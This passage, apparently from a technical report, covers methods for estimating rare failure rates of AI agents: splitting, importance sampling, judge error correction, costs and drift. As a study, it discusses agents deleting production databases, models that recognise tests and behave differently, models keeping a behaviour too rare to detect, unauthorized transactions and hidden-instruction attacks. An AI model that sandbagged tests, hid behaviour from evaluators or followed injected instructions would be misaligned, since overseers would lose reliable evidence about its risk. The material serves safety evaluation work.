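| Method | One layer, $\alpha = 1.5$ | Four layers, $\alpha = 1.5$ | One layer, $\alpha = 2$ | Four layers, $\alpha = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting on activations | 17 | 28 | 670 | 4,500 |
| QLD | 67 | 47 | 8 | 860 |
| ITGIS | 225 | 707 | 84,000 | 540,000 |
| MHIS | 456 | 380 | 310,000 | 280,000 |

The best method depends on $\alpha$. QLD tends to overestimate, which is penalized only lightly at $\alpha = 2$. The splitting method is less biased overall, but its estimates are sometimes far too low. A safety evaluator who most wants to avoid underestimating the failure rate might therefore prefer QLD, even though its estimates are typically less accurate.

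Importance sampling, which ranks first in Wu and Hilton's comparison, ranks last here because of its zero estimates. Its loss depends on $\varepsilon$. With the paper's value for $\alpha = 1.5$, the loss from a zero is about 10 times the loss from a tenfold error when the true rate is 1 in a billion, and about 110 times when it is 1 in 10 million. In the paper, the rank of importance sampling can change at the largest values of $\varepsilon$ tested. It is simpler to report how often each method returns zero and to score the other estimates separately.

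Noise in the references also matters. At a rate of 1 in a billion, 4.3 billion inputs produce the target about four times, for a relative error of 48%. Choosing targets by their observed rates adds a bias. A token with a true rate of 0.5 in a billion has about a 7% chance of appearing at least five times. If it does, it qualifies as a target, and its reference is at least 2.3 times its true rate. When the paper excluded targets with fewer than 20 or 50 appearances, splitting no longer consistently beat QLD at $\alpha = 1.5$. Splitting still did better when the score gave extra weight to the rarest remaining targets.

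The most useful result for evaluators is that repeated estimates can agree closely and still be wrong. The splitting method was run five times on each of 264 targets, and the five estimates for a target typically agreed to within about 25%. But across targets, the errors had a standard deviation of between 0.7 and 3.1 orders of magnitude. Some estimates were wrong by a factor of a thousand, and an evaluator who judged the method by its repeatability would have trusted them.

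The likely cause of the low estimates is the distribution fitted to the activations. On 12 hard targets, a normal distribution gave estimates at least 1,000 times too low for 92% of them, compared with 8% for the paper's default, which makes extreme values more likely. Even runs whose final estimates were far too low passed the usual checks on the Markov chains. Ordinary splitting avoids this error because it continues an agent's real rollouts instead of sampling from a fitted distribution.

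### Whether the sampled failures are the right ones

PosteriorBench (Xun et al.) tests whether a proposal produces the same mixture of failures as the target model. It uses only tasks with at least 500 real failures, which keeps the relative error of each reference rate below 5%, and sets aside 250 failures per task to score the proposals.

They also measured the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence. The forward divergence described earlier averages over the target's failures, while the reverse averages over the proposal's failures and is large if the proposal produces failures that would be unusual for the target.

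The database agent with two routes to deletion shows the difference. The account switch causes two-thirds of the target's deletions, but the steered agent produced it in only about 2 of every million deletions. If the steered agent is otherwise faithful within each route, the forward divergence is about 8.1 and the reverse divergence only about 1.1. The reverse divergence is small because the bad-script deletions are realistic. It also limits how far the estimate can fall:

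$$\hat p \ge p\,e^{-D_{\text{reverse}}},$$

where both $\hat p$ and the divergence come from the same sampled failures. Here $e^{-1.1}$ is one-third, which matches the underestimate in the earlier example. The evaluator can't use this limit as a safety margin, however, because calculating the divergence requires the true rate.

Xun and colleagues also used 960 draws from each proposal to estimate the failure rate. Of the 4,968 proposals that failed in at least about 10% of their draws, 1,394 had a forward divergence low enough that 960 draws should have sufficed, and their median estimate was only 7% too low. Most of the others underestimated the rate, and the error grew with the number of draws the proposal needed. The most accurate uncombined method, training on real failures at the largest budget, was off by a factor of about four on average. The best methods based on system prompts were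 off by a factor of 20 to 90. An evaluator should therefore expect an importance sampling estimate to be too low unless there is evidence that the proposal covers the target's failures.

### Choosing an error metric

A small example of apparent bias shows why the choice of metric matters. Suppose the true rate is 1 in 100,000, and an estimator returns 0.2 in 100,000 in 90% of tests and 8.2 in 100,000 in the other 10%. Its average is

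$$0.9 \times 0.2 + 0.1 \times 8.2 = 1.0,$$

so it is unbiased. But nine out of ten evaluators who used it once would report a fifth of the true rate.

The table compares this skewed estimator with one that always returns 0.5 in 100,000 and with naive Monte Carlo using 100,000 rollouts. For the 95% confidence interval, the first two are assumed to use plus or minus half the estimate, and naive Monte Carlo uses the standard exact interval for a count.

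| Estimator | Error of the average | Tests that give zero | Intervals that contain the true rate | 95th percentile of log error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skewed | None | 0% | 0% | 0.91 |
| Always half the true rate | 50% too low | 0% | 0% | 0.30 |
| Naive Monte Carlo | None | 37% | 98% | Infinite |

The log error is $|\log_{10}(\hat p/p)|$, so a value of 1 means the estimate is off by a factor of ten. Yang and colleagues use its 95th percentile, the value that the error stays at or below in 95% of tests, and count an estimate of zero as an infinite error. They prefer this percentile to the mean squared relative error because a few huge overestimates can dominate a mean. An estimate of zero adds only 1 to the sum of squared relative errors, while an estimate 100 times too high adds 9,801. If such an overestimate occurs once in 1,000 tests, a comparison based on 100 tests will probably not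 include one and will make the estimator look much better than it is.

The 95th percentile is the best single guide to the result an evaluator will get from one test. But it doesn't reflect how large the errors are in the worst 5% of tests, and it can make an estimator with a steady bias, such as the second one in the table, look better than it is. The error of the average can reveal such a bias if there are enough repetitions to include the rare high estimates.

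Coverage is the share of confidence intervals that contain the true rate. It matters for release decisions because an evaluator who doesn't know the true rate can still report an interval. None of the language-model studies discussed here measures coverage. Naive Monte Carlo has excellent coverage in the table, but only because its intervals are wide. After a test with no failures, its interval runs from 0 to 3.7 in 100,000. Coverage is therefore informative only when reported with the width of the intervals.

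### A validation test for the database agent

To validate a splitting method for the database agent, an evaluator could build a sealed copy of the cloud account and add a decoy, a second database that looks like production but holds nothing of value. A planted failure is a deletion of the decoy after two altered tool replies. Three routes lead to it:

| Route | First altered reply | Second altered reply |
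|---|---|---|
| Mistaken copy | The list of resources omits the decoy's production tag | The usage report omits its recent traffic |
| Wrong account | A login switches the session to the decoy's account | The command line stops showing the account name |
| Hidden | A colleague chooses it | The same colleague chooses it |

The designer of the progress score knows the first two routes. The colleague who builds the hidden route keeps it secret until all the tests are finished.

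For each route, the evaluator or the colleague forces both altered replies in enough rollouts to see about 100 deletions. They then set the draws so that the three planted rates add up to 1 in 1,000, 1 in 100,000 or 1 in a million. At the highest rate, 20,000 ordinary rollouts should contain about 20 planted failures. A count of 5 or 50 would mean the draws or the failure rule didn't work as intended.

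The evaluator then runs 20 complete splitting tests at each of the three rates, each from new starting rollouts. If each test takes 2,000 runs of up to ten minutes, the 60 tests take up to 2.3 years of agent time, or just over a week on 100 machines. Twenty tests are enough to detect badly wrong confidence intervals, because if the intervals have 95% coverage, the chance that four or more of the 20 miss the true rate is less than 2%. Establishing the 95th percentile of log error takes more tests. To claim with 95% confidence that at least 95% of estimates fall within a factor of ten of the true rate, the evaluator would need 59 tests without an exception. The evaluator can run that many on the scripted agent with little compute, but only as a check on the code.

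The evaluator should compare the estimates route by route, because the total can look accurate even when the method misses a route. If the method never found a route that caused 80% of the planted failures, the estimated total would be a fifth of the true rate, which is still within a factor of ten.

The result for the hidden route shows how well the score works for failures its designer didn't foresee. Suppose the hidden route has a rate of 1 in 100,000 and each test begins with 1,000 rollouts. If the score never rises along this route, a hidden failure will appear in only about 1% of tests. If hidden failures appear in 12 of the 20 tests, the score is responding to warning signs its designer wasn't told about. If they appear in none, the evaluator should assume that the method's estimates for natural failures also leave out unforeseen routes.

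Once the designer has seen the hidden route, the next version of the score needs a new hidden route. The evaluator must also switch off the altered replies before estimating the natural failure rate, because a missing tag could also lead the agent to delete the production database.

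## What branching costs compared with plain sampling

Even if an estimator passes a validation test like the one in the last section, spending the same money on ordinary rollouts might have given a better estimate. To compare methods fairly, an evaluator multiplies each estimate's squared relative error by the total cost of producing it. Glasserman and colleagues call the product of variance and expected effort the work-normalized variance. Running a test ten times and averaging the results costs ten times as much and divides the squared error by ten, so the product doesn't depend on the size of the test.

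The gain of a method is the product for naive Monte Carlo divided by the product for that method. If an ordinary rollout costs $c_0$, and a splitting test costs $K$ and has a squared relative error of $v$, then for a small failure rate $p$,

$$\text{gain} \approx \frac{c_0}{p\,v\,K}.$$

A gain of 5 means the same accuracy for a fifth of the money.

Compute also determines how many levels to use, because each extra level lowers the idealized variance but requires more runs. For a one-in-a-million failure, if all partial runs use the same compute, reaching a squared relative error of 1 takes 324 runs with six levels, 295 with nine and 398 with 20. The best spacing gives a run that reaches one level a probability of about 0.2 of reaching the next.

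### Prices for the database agent

Suppose a full rollout of the database agent takes 40 turns and ten minutes. The instructions are 10,000 tokens long, and each turn adds 250 tokens from the model and 750 from its tools. The model needs the whole transcript on every turn, but providers can store the results of processing earlier text and charge less when they reuse them. The prices here are invented.

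| Item | Amount per rollout | Price | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | 10,000 tokens | $10 per million | $0.10 |
| Reading new text | 39,000 tokens | $2 per million | $0.08 |
| Re-reading earlier text | 1.14 million tokens | $0.20 per million | $0.23 |
| Environment | 10 minutes | $0.12 per hour | $0.02 |
| Total | | | $0.43 |

Re-reading is the largest cost, and it makes late turns more expensive than early ones. Suppose again that the agent lists the production database 30% of the way through a run and writes the bad script at 60%. A copy that starts at the script has 40% of the turns left but costs 47% as much as a full rollout.

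In the 1,700-run splitting test, the 1,000 starting rollouts cost $424 and the 700 copies cost $163. The saves and restores add $7 at one cent each. A judge model that rates every turn until the bad script appears makes about 45,000 ratings, which add $226 at half a cent each. The total is $820.

This assumes that copies can use the stored version of the transcript they share. If that version expired before the copies started, each would have to process the transcript from scratch, and the test would cost another $38. Running all the copies of a state close together in time cuts the extra cost to about $1, because only one of them has to process the full transcript.

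### Good, middling and useless scores

With a good score, all states at a level are equally dangerous. The middling score is the one from the earlier section on splitting, where only one in ten states at the first level is dangerous. The useless score crosses its levels just as often but is unrelated to deletions.

| Method | Squared relative error of one test | Cost of one test | Cost of a 10% relative error | Gain |
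|---|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting, good score | 0.29 | $820 | $24,000 | 180 |
| Splitting, middling score | 1.15 | $820 | $94,000 | 45 |
| Splitting, useless score | 99 | $820 | $8.1 million | 0.5 |
| Naive Monte Carlo, 1,000 rollouts | 100 | $427 | $4.3 million | 1 |

With the useless score, 99% of deletions happen in runs that the evaluator never copies, so the estimate is about as accurate as one from 1,000 ordinary rollouts but takes almost twice as much compute. Fixed splitting limits the loss because it lets every starting rollout finish. Weighted Ensemble sampling can do worse because it drops some runs.

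### Break-even points

Splitting is worthwhile only when the failure is rare. With a good score, three equally likely steps and the same prices, it improves on plain sampling by a factor of about 240 when the failure rate is 1 in 100,000, 13 at 1 in 1,000, 3.4 at 1 in 100, and barely above 1 at 1 in 10.

These gains don't include the cost of preparing the test. If building the sealed environments and the score costs $10,000, and the evaluator wants a relative error of 10%, splitting saves money only when failures are rarer than about 1 in 280. If a relative error of 30% is enough, failures must be rarer than about 1 in 2,200, because the naive test is cheaper and splitting can save less.

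A learned score can cost far more to prepare. The classifier described earlier, which predicts bad scripts from the model's activations, might need a million labeled rollouts, which would cost $427,000. Those rollouts would also contain about ten deletions, enough to estimate the failure rate to within about 32%. If that precision were enough, an evaluator wouldn't need the classifier, unless it also worked for later versions of the agent.

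The timing of the forks matters less, because the starting rollouts account for most of the cost wherever the forks come. If both levels came in the first few turns, so that every copy cost as much as a full rollout, the test would cost about $960, for a gain of about 150. If both came in the last two turns, it would cost about $660, for a gain of about 220.

In the database test, a judge that gives a good score could cost about $3 per rating before branching lost its advantage over naive Monte Carlo. But an evaluator usually has a cheaper alternative, such as a program that counts milestones. If that program gives a middling score for free and the judge gives a good one, the judge is worth using only if it costs less than about four cents per rating. If the agent has to wait five seconds for each rating, the judge also adds more than three minutes to a ten-minute rollout.

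### Making the test cheaper

The rule of making enough copies that, on average, one reaches the next level ignores what rollouts cost. In the database test, finding a new entry state takes about 100 starting rollouts, so it makes sense to run more copies from each one. Making 40 copies at the first level instead of 20 raises the cost to about $1,020, but it lowers the squared relative error from 0.29 to 0.20 and raises the gain from about 180 to 214. This works only with a good score. If most entry states are harmless, the money is better spent on more starting rollouts.

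The evaluator can also stop runs that look unlikely to reach the failure. In their queueing simulations, Glasserman and colleagues ended a run once the queue was ten customers shorter than when the run started. In one test this cut the average run from 75 steps to 17, and the relative error fell from 22% to 12% for the same computing time. Stopping runs early introduces a small bias, because a queue that has shrunk may still grow again.

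For the database agent, ending every starting rollout that hasn't listed the production database by turn 24 would save about $280 of the $820. It would also bias the estimate, because the test would miss any later deletion in those rollouts by a route nobody had foreseen. Russian roulette, which Kahn and Mann listed alongside splitting, avoids this bias. The evaluator continues one in four of these rollouts, chosen at random, and multiplies its weight by four. This saves about $210 and keeps the estimate right on average, but an unforeseen deletion late in a run is a quarter as likely to appear in the test and counts four times as much if it does.

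### Waiting for the slowest run

Naive Monte Carlo uses many machines efficiently because no rollout has to wait for another. Fixed splitting is nearly as efficient because the number of copies doesn't depend on other runs, so copies can start as soon as a run reaches a level. With enough machines, the whole test takes little longer than one rollout.

Adaptive splitting and Weighted Ensemble sampling require comparing runs to choose which to copy. Liu and colleagues regroup all their unfinished responses at every checkpoint, which causes little delay when each response has just gained 16 tokens. An agent's turns vary much more in duration, because one command may list a directory while another runs a long set of tests.

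Suppose 1,000 agents work through ten stages, each of which takes one minute 99% of the time and ten minutes 1% of the time. An agent working alone finishes in 10.9 minutes on average. If all the agents must wait for the slowest at the end of each stage, almost every stage takes ten minutes, so the test takes about 100 minutes and the machines are idle 89% of the time. The evaluator can run other tests in the idle time, or pause the waiting environments if the provider doesn't charge for paused machines, but neither shortens the test.

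Replacing one run at a time is slower still. With 100 runs and a failure rate of 1 in 100,000, adaptive splitting makes about 1,146 replacements in sequence. If each takes five minutes, the sequence takes four days, however many machines are available. Replacing the ten lowest-scoring runs in parallel each round takes about 109 rounds, or at most 18 hours if no replacement takes longer than ten minutes.

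### Costs measured in agent training

Researchers who train agents by reinforcement learning already fork them from saved states, so their experiments show what resources forking takes in practice. But these experiments measure how quickly an agent improves, not how accurately a probability can be estimated.

The usual method, GRPO, starts several independent runs of each task and rewards those that do better than the group's average. Branching Policy Optimization, which He and colleagues introduced in July 2026, completes one run, returns to the steps where the model was least certain what to do, and starts alternative runs from there. They tested it on a simulated shopping site (WebShop), text-based household tasks (ALFWorld) and software repairs (SWE-bench Verified).

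| Environment | Time to save a state | Average run | Training time with branching | Training time with GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 0.04 seconds | 11.4 seconds | 8.2 hours | 13.5 hours |
| ALFWorld | 0.14 seconds | 9.1 seconds | 11.4 hours | 17.0 hours |
| SWE-bench Verified | 1.9 seconds | 182 seconds | 47.6 hours | 74.1 hours |

Branching cut the training time needed to reach GRPO's final success rate by 33% to 39%, with about 39% fewer updates to the model. He and colleagues put the overhead from snapshots at 0.6% to 4.2%, but their timings imply about 6% for ALFWorld with four snapshots per run, which is still small.

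The paper claims equal computation, but this is only roughly true because it matches the number of finished runs rather than the number of tokens. Its main setting produces 13 runs per task, which are then cut to eight to match GRPO. The extra runs probably explain little of the improvement. On WebShop, 13 runs without branching gave a success rate of 62.4%, compared with 62.1% for GRPO and 67.8% for branching.

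These savings don't carry over to failure rates, for a mathematical reason. Let $Y$ be 1 if a run fails and 0 if it doesn't, and let $V(s)$ be the probability of failure from a saved state $s$. Then

$$\mathrm{Var}(Y) = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid s)\big] + \mathrm{Var}\big(V(s)\big).$$

Training compares copies started from the same state, so differences between states, which make up the right-hand term, cancel out. He et al. measured a training signal with roughly half the variance of GRPO's. But a failure-rate estimate has to average over states, so the right-hand term remains.

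*Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports processor time in more detail. Its method takes a coding agent's finished run, forks it at up to four steps, starts each fork with a different action, and judges the original action by the difference in outcome. Training on 24,000 ordinary runs took 321 hours of processor time on H100 chips, compared with 188 for GRPO. The ordinary runs took 164 of the 321 hours, the forks took 133, and updating the model took 24. With at most four forks per run, each fork took on average at least about a fifth as much processor time as a full run.

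The forking method still did better than GRPO when both had the same time on the same machine, including waits and retries. It solved 41.7% of the benchmark's tasks, while GRPO completed 37,824 runs and solved 36.7%. In a smaller test with one training run per setting, Li and colleagues multiplied the overhead of saving, restoring and replaying. The forking method scored 36.2% at the normal overhead, 34.8% at double and 33.2% at four times, while GRPO scored 33.4%. The advantage disappeared somewhere between two and four times the normal overhead. Splitting can tolerate much more overhead when the failure rate is 1 in 100,000. With a good score, splitting in the database test would break even with plain sampling at about $200 per restore.

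These figures leave out some drawbacks of unreliable environments. Li and colleagues first ran each task's correct solution three times and dropped tasks whose test results varied, which removed 6.8% of one collection and 9.4% of another. A safety evaluator who did the same might drop the tasks most likely to go wrong.

An evaluator also couldn't estimate a failure rate by counting the failures among either method's forks, because both methods choose where to fork after seeing the whole run, and Li and colleagues' copies can't repeat the original action.

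### What the published gains count

The published gains for rare-event estimators all come from single text responses, so none includes the cost of an environment or of restoring one.

| Method | Reported gain over naive Monte Carlo | What counts as cost | What the gain leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation steering | 10 to 20 | Responses per request | The search for a proposal |
| Iterative Unalignment | Over 800 | Computation for training and sampling | Design of the surrogate |
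| Logit path extrapolation | Up to 30 | Rollouts, including the search | Making the less safe variant |
| Weighted Ensemble, selected clusters | Just over 1 to 57 | Responses | Fitting the clusters and scoring unfinished responses |
| Weighted Ensemble, random groups | 0.15 to 0.33 | Responses | Regrouping |

The gain of 57 for Weighted Ensemble deserves little trust. It comes from one story opening, where the estimates had a standard deviation of 1.05 in 100,000, but closely related clusters on the same opening gave standard deviations from about 6 to 34 in 100,000. On the cabinet opening, the best gain was about 2.

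Leaving a computation out of the comparison matters less when the evaluator can reuse its result many times. If Angell and colleagues had drawn 10,000 trial responses for each of the 31 or so requests in their search for a proposal, the search would have used about as much compute as their estimates for all 313 requests, and the true gain would have been half the reported one. If they had estimated 10,000 requests with the same proposal, the search would have added only 3% to the compute. Yang and colleagues train a new proposal for every failure they study, so the training compute has to be counted each time.

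## Errors that none of the estimators corrects

Even a test with unlimited runs can give the wrong failure rate. The grader may misjudge some runs, the agent may behave differently because it recognizes the test, the test may leave out tasks the agent meets in use, and the agent may change after the test.

### False alarms

A program can check whether a database still exists. Failures such as deception usually need a judge model to decide whether a finished run failed. Let $r$ be the share of real failures that the judge flags, and $f$ the share of harmless runs that it flags by mistake. If the true failure rate is $p$, the share of all runs flagged is

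$$p_{\text{flag}} = r\,p + f(1-p).$$

Suppose the true failure rate is 1 in a million and the judge catches every failure but wrongly flags 1 in 10,000 harmless runs. It then flags about 101 runs per million, so failures look about 100 times as common as they are. Missed failures distort the estimate less, because missing half of them only halves it. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) derives the same result for rare rule-breaking content on Pinterest and tunes its judge mainly to avoid false alarms.

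Judges of agent transcripts raise false alarms on far more than 1 in 10,000 runs. In *StepShield* (2026), the best judge caught 95.4% of rogue runs and wrongly flagged 5.6% of the others. About 60% of its flags were correct when 8.1% of runs were rogue. If only 1 run in 100,000 were rogue, about 1 flag in 5,900 would be correct. In *trajectory-judge* (2026), judges' false-alarm rates on clean runs ranged from 0% to 100%. Even where the observed rate was 0%, the 95% interval extended to 4%.

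### Why the correction fails for rare failures

Solving the formula for $p$ gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, which comes from medical testing:

$$p = \frac{p_{\text{flag}} - f}{r - f}.$$

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends this correction for language-model judges, with $r$ and $f$ estimated from cases that people have checked. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) notes that the variance of the result grows as $1/(r-f)^2$, so a poor judge, with $r$ close to $f$, makes the result unstable.

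When failures are rare, the correction is unstable even for a good judge, because it takes the difference between two nearly equal numbers, which in the example are 101 and 100 per million. If the evaluator's estimate of $f$ is 2% too high, the corrected failure rate is negative. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used the correction to estimate how often reviews of scientific papers overlap, and set negative results to zero. Its judge had a false-alarm rate of 3.2%, so any flagged rate below 3.2% became an estimate of zero.

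To keep the error from $f$ below half the true rate, the evaluator needs about

$$n = \frac{4f}{p^2}$$

harmless runs that people have checked. That is 400 million runs in this example, and 4 million for the database agent, which fails once in 100,000 rollouts.

Having people read the flagged runs takes far less work. In a million ordinary rollouts of the database agent, this judge would flag about 100 harmless runs and 10 real deletions, so reviewers would read about 110 transcripts. Checking flags is essential in a splitting test. With 1,000 starting rollouts, the judge has about a 10% chance of wrongly flagging at least one, and a single false alarm with a weight of 1/1,000 adds 100 times the true rate to the estimate.

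Human reviewers also make mistakes. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) reports that two experts agreed on 89.3% of the 84 web-agent runs that both had labeled. A failure rule that a program can check against the environment's final state is safer than a human or model judge.

### Missed failures and unusual runs

Reading the flagged runs doesn't reveal failures that the judge missed. Li showed three judges the patches that 35 coding agents had written for 250 software problems, but not the test results. The judges accepted a median of 40%, 66% and 66% of failed patches, and they accepted more of the failures of stronger agents. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a judge of working transaction agents detected about a fifth of the known defect patterns. In one set of runs it flagged nothing, and no formula can estimate a failure rate from that result.

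A judge's error rate also depends on the kind of run. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) cites an analysis in which three judges recognized 84% to 88% of successful web-agent runs in the shortest third, but only 18% to 48% in the longest third, and counted the rest as failures.

Splitting and steering make this problem worse because they concentrate on runs that resemble failures. In the 1,700-run test of the database agent, the last 500 runs all contain a script that would delete the production database, and the agent deletes it in only 2% of them. If a judge that reads only transcripts wrongly flagged 1% of the other runs as failures, the estimate would be about 49% too high, even if the judge made no mistakes on ordinary runs. A steered model may also write text unlike anything researchers tested the judge on.

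Dobi and colleagues therefore measure the judge's errors on cases sampled the same way as those used for the estimate. This makes the correction practical for splitting. If people checked 500 harmless runs from the last level, the uncertainty in $f$ would add an error of about 22% to the estimated failure rate. However, the 500 runs would have to come from separate states rather than from copies of the same ten scripts.

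For missed failures, Ameur and colleagues recommend a random human audit. People check run $i$ with a known probability $\varphi_i$, and the estimate is

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[m_i + \frac{R_i}{\varphi_i}(Y_i - m_i)\right],$$

where $m_i$ is a prediction based on the judge's verdict, $R_i$ is 1 if a person checked the run and 0 otherwise, and $Y_i$ is the person's verdict. The estimate is right on average even if the predictions are poor. In a simulated comparison of four agents, the Rogan–Gladen correction was off by up to 24.5 percentage points, while the audit kept the bias below 0.3.

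Those agents succeeded and failed often. Suppose instead that a judge misses half of the database agent's deletions, leaving five undetected in a million rollouts. People would have to read 10,000 transcripts to audit 1% of the runs, and they would still have a 95% chance of finding none of the five. Auditing all 500 runs at the last level of a splitting test is feasible, but it can't find missed failures on routes that the progress score doesn't cover.

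### When the model recognizes a test

If an agent behaves differently when it recognizes a test, even a perfect estimator measures its failure rate in tests, not in use. Williams and colleagues had separate copies of GPT-5.2 classify that model's transcripts as tests or real use. The copies labeled 98.9% to 100% of the runs from each kind of conventional test as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 models on the same kind of task. Given one test transcript and one real one, the models would rank the test as more test-like 76% to 89% of the time. Within each commercial family, the newest model did best.

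These figures measure whether models can recognize a test when asked. Models mention being tested less often when they are not asked. GPT-5.2's written reasoning referred to being evaluated in 1.2% of runs in one group of alignment tests and 26.8% in another. But in June 2026, Anthropic reported that its model Mythos 5 showed significant rates of evaluation awareness that it did not always put into words.

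The size of the possible error depends on which of these measures matters. Suppose a model recognizes a share $a$ of its test runs, never fails in those, and fails at its normal rate in the rest. Its normal rate is then the measured rate divided by $1-a$, which is about 1.37 times the measured rate if $a$ is 26.8% and about 90 times if $a$ is 98.9%.

Evidence on whether recognizing a test changes a model's behavior is mixed. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes one study in which awareness stated in the reasoning had little effect on open-weight models, another in which it made Kimi K2.5 refuse more often, and a third in which it reduced covert actions. It also describes an experiment in which training on documents about test design made models score as safer, although the models never mentioned tests. Recognition can also bias the estimated failure rate upward, because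 a model that believes its surroundings are simulated may take harmful actions that it would otherwise avoid.

Researchers have also found that models can take an action at a low rate they choose, so a model could in principle hide a behavior by keeping it too rare for a test to detect.

Simulations based on real conversations make a model less likely to recognize a test. In the study by Williams and colleagues, all three measures of awareness were within a factor of 2.6 of the rates in real use. Evaluators can also suppress awareness inside the model. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model to behave differently in tests, then adjusted its activations so that it behaved in a test as it did with real users. This requires access to the model's internals, and the resulting failure rate belongs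 to the altered model. The check is still useful because a large rise in failures would suggest that the original estimate was too low. When neither approach is convincing, an evaluator can decline to give a rate. The same paper reports that one outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognize the test.

### Whether steering and restoring give the test away

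Models can sometimes detect that someone has altered their activations. According to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), open-weight models detected added steering vectors at moderate rates and never reported one that wasn't there. However, the models tested in *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) couldn't reliably tell a change to their activations from a change to their input, so they may have detected only that something was unusual.

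If a steered model notices the steering and behaves well, importance sampling becomes less efficient because the model fails less often. The weights still correct for the difference, as long as the steered model can produce all the target's failures. They don't correct for the target model's own awareness of the test, because the target's token probabilities already reflect it. Extrapolation from a less safe model has no weights, so any change in behavior caused by that model's awareness would distort the estimate.

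In splitting, the weights correct only for the copying, so a clue that appears only after a restore biases the estimate. A history written by another model also contains a clue in its writing style. In *EvalDetectBench*, models judged conversations written by Claude to be more like real use than those written by GPT or Gemini models, and the difference remained when the tested model rewrote up to the last nine messages. An evaluator could ask the agent the same recognition question at the end of restored and uninterrupted runs. A higher rate of "yes" after restored runs would reveal a clue, but equal rates wouldn't rule out a change in behavior, since Wang and colleagues found that models often resist inserted text without identifying it.

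### Missing tasks and hostile inputs

A precise failure rate on one set of tasks gives no information about the others. Let $h$ be the share of real use that the test leaves out, $p_c$ the failure rate on the tasks it covers, and $u$ an upper limit on the failure rate for the rest. The overall rate is at most

$$(1-h)\,p_c + h\,u.$$

Suppose the database agent fails once in 100,000 rollouts on the tasks that make up 99% of its use, and once in 100 on the other 1%. Its overall failure rate is then about 11 times the rate measured on the main tasks. If nobody has tested the missing tasks, $u$ is 1 and the limit is just over 1 in 100, however precise the main estimate is. If 3,000 rollouts on them produce no failures, $u$ falls to 1 in 1,000 and the limit to about 2 in 100,000. Testing the missing tasks is a better use of 3,000 rollouts than repeating the main test, but testers must know which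 tasks are missing and be able to build them.

Attackers can change how often an agent encounters the situations that lead to failure. Someone who wants the database deleted can make sure the agent encounters the misleading configuration file from the first section on every attempt. The file leads to a deletion in 10% of attempts, so the chance of at least one deletion in ten independent attempts is 65%.

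A more useful measure for hostile inputs is the chance that an attack succeeds within a given number of attempts. The security company Gray Swan tested 1,810 attacks that hide instructions in material an agent reads, such as a web page. OpenAI reports that the estimated chance of at least one success in 15 attempts, averaged over the behaviors tested, was 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

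If every attempt on Astra had the same independent chance of success, 8.5% would imply about 0.6% per attempt. The 8.5% could also mean that attacks nearly always succeed in 8.5% of scenarios and never in the others. In that case, an attacker who found a weak scenario could keep using it, so evaluators should report the results by scenario. Even those results would cover only known attacks. A new attack may succeed more often, and no sample of past attacks puts an upper limit on its success rate.

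### When an estimate expires

An estimate applies to one combination of model, instructions, tools and permissions. OpenAI tested models in simulated workplaces designed to provoke mistakes, with and without a policy telling them when to ask the user for approval. Adding the policy cut GPT-5.6 Sol's overall rate of misaligned outcomes from 18.8% to 8.0%, and its rate of unauthorized transactions from 38.0% to 7.4%. Astra's overall rate fell only from 3.4% to 3.0%, so an evaluator couldn't have predicted the effect on one model from the effect on the other.

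Rates can also drift while a model is in use. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of a typical behavior varied more during one model's deployment than from one model to the next, although updates to the instructions may explain part of this.

The correction for judge error also goes out of date when the agent changes. Li compared successive versions of coding agents and corrected each new version's score with the judge's error rates on the old one. This correction raised the average error in the comparison from 3.8 to 19.5 percentage points.

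Developers sometimes argue that a new model is safe because it resembles one they have already assessed. In July 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 pointed out that the company had rated the alignment risk of the more capable Fable 5 as very low, and that Opus 5 showed no new concerning properties. In September, Anthropic rated the risk for its newer models as low rather than very low, citing greater uncertainty after disclosures of incidents in cybersecurity tests. An assessment that depends on an earlier one needs to be reviewed whenever the evidence behind the earlier one changes.

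The best remedy is to repeat the test after every significant change. The evaluator can reuse the sealed environments and the progress score, although a new version may fail in ways the old score doesn't cover. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the database agent's failure rate, the evaluator would need to run the 1,700-run test about ten times on each version, which would cost about $8,000 per version at the prices assumed earlier. That cost is reasonable for a new model but probably not for a weekly edit to the agent's instructions.

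When an agent changes only slightly, the evaluator can score stored rollouts under the new version and treat the old version as a proposal policy. This needs no new rollouts, but it requires token probabilities from both versions and unchanged tools. It also has importance sampling's problems of weight collapse and under-coverage.

Continuous monitoring can show when an estimate has become outdated, but an evaluator who checks the estimate repeatedly needs wider intervals. In simulations by Ameur and colleagues, evaluators recomputed an ordinary 95% interval after every run, up to 3,000 runs. The interval contained the true rate at every check in only 53.5% of the simulations, compared with 99.5% for a method designed for repeated checking. That method's guarantee holds only if the agent stays the same, so the evaluator has to start a new count after each update.
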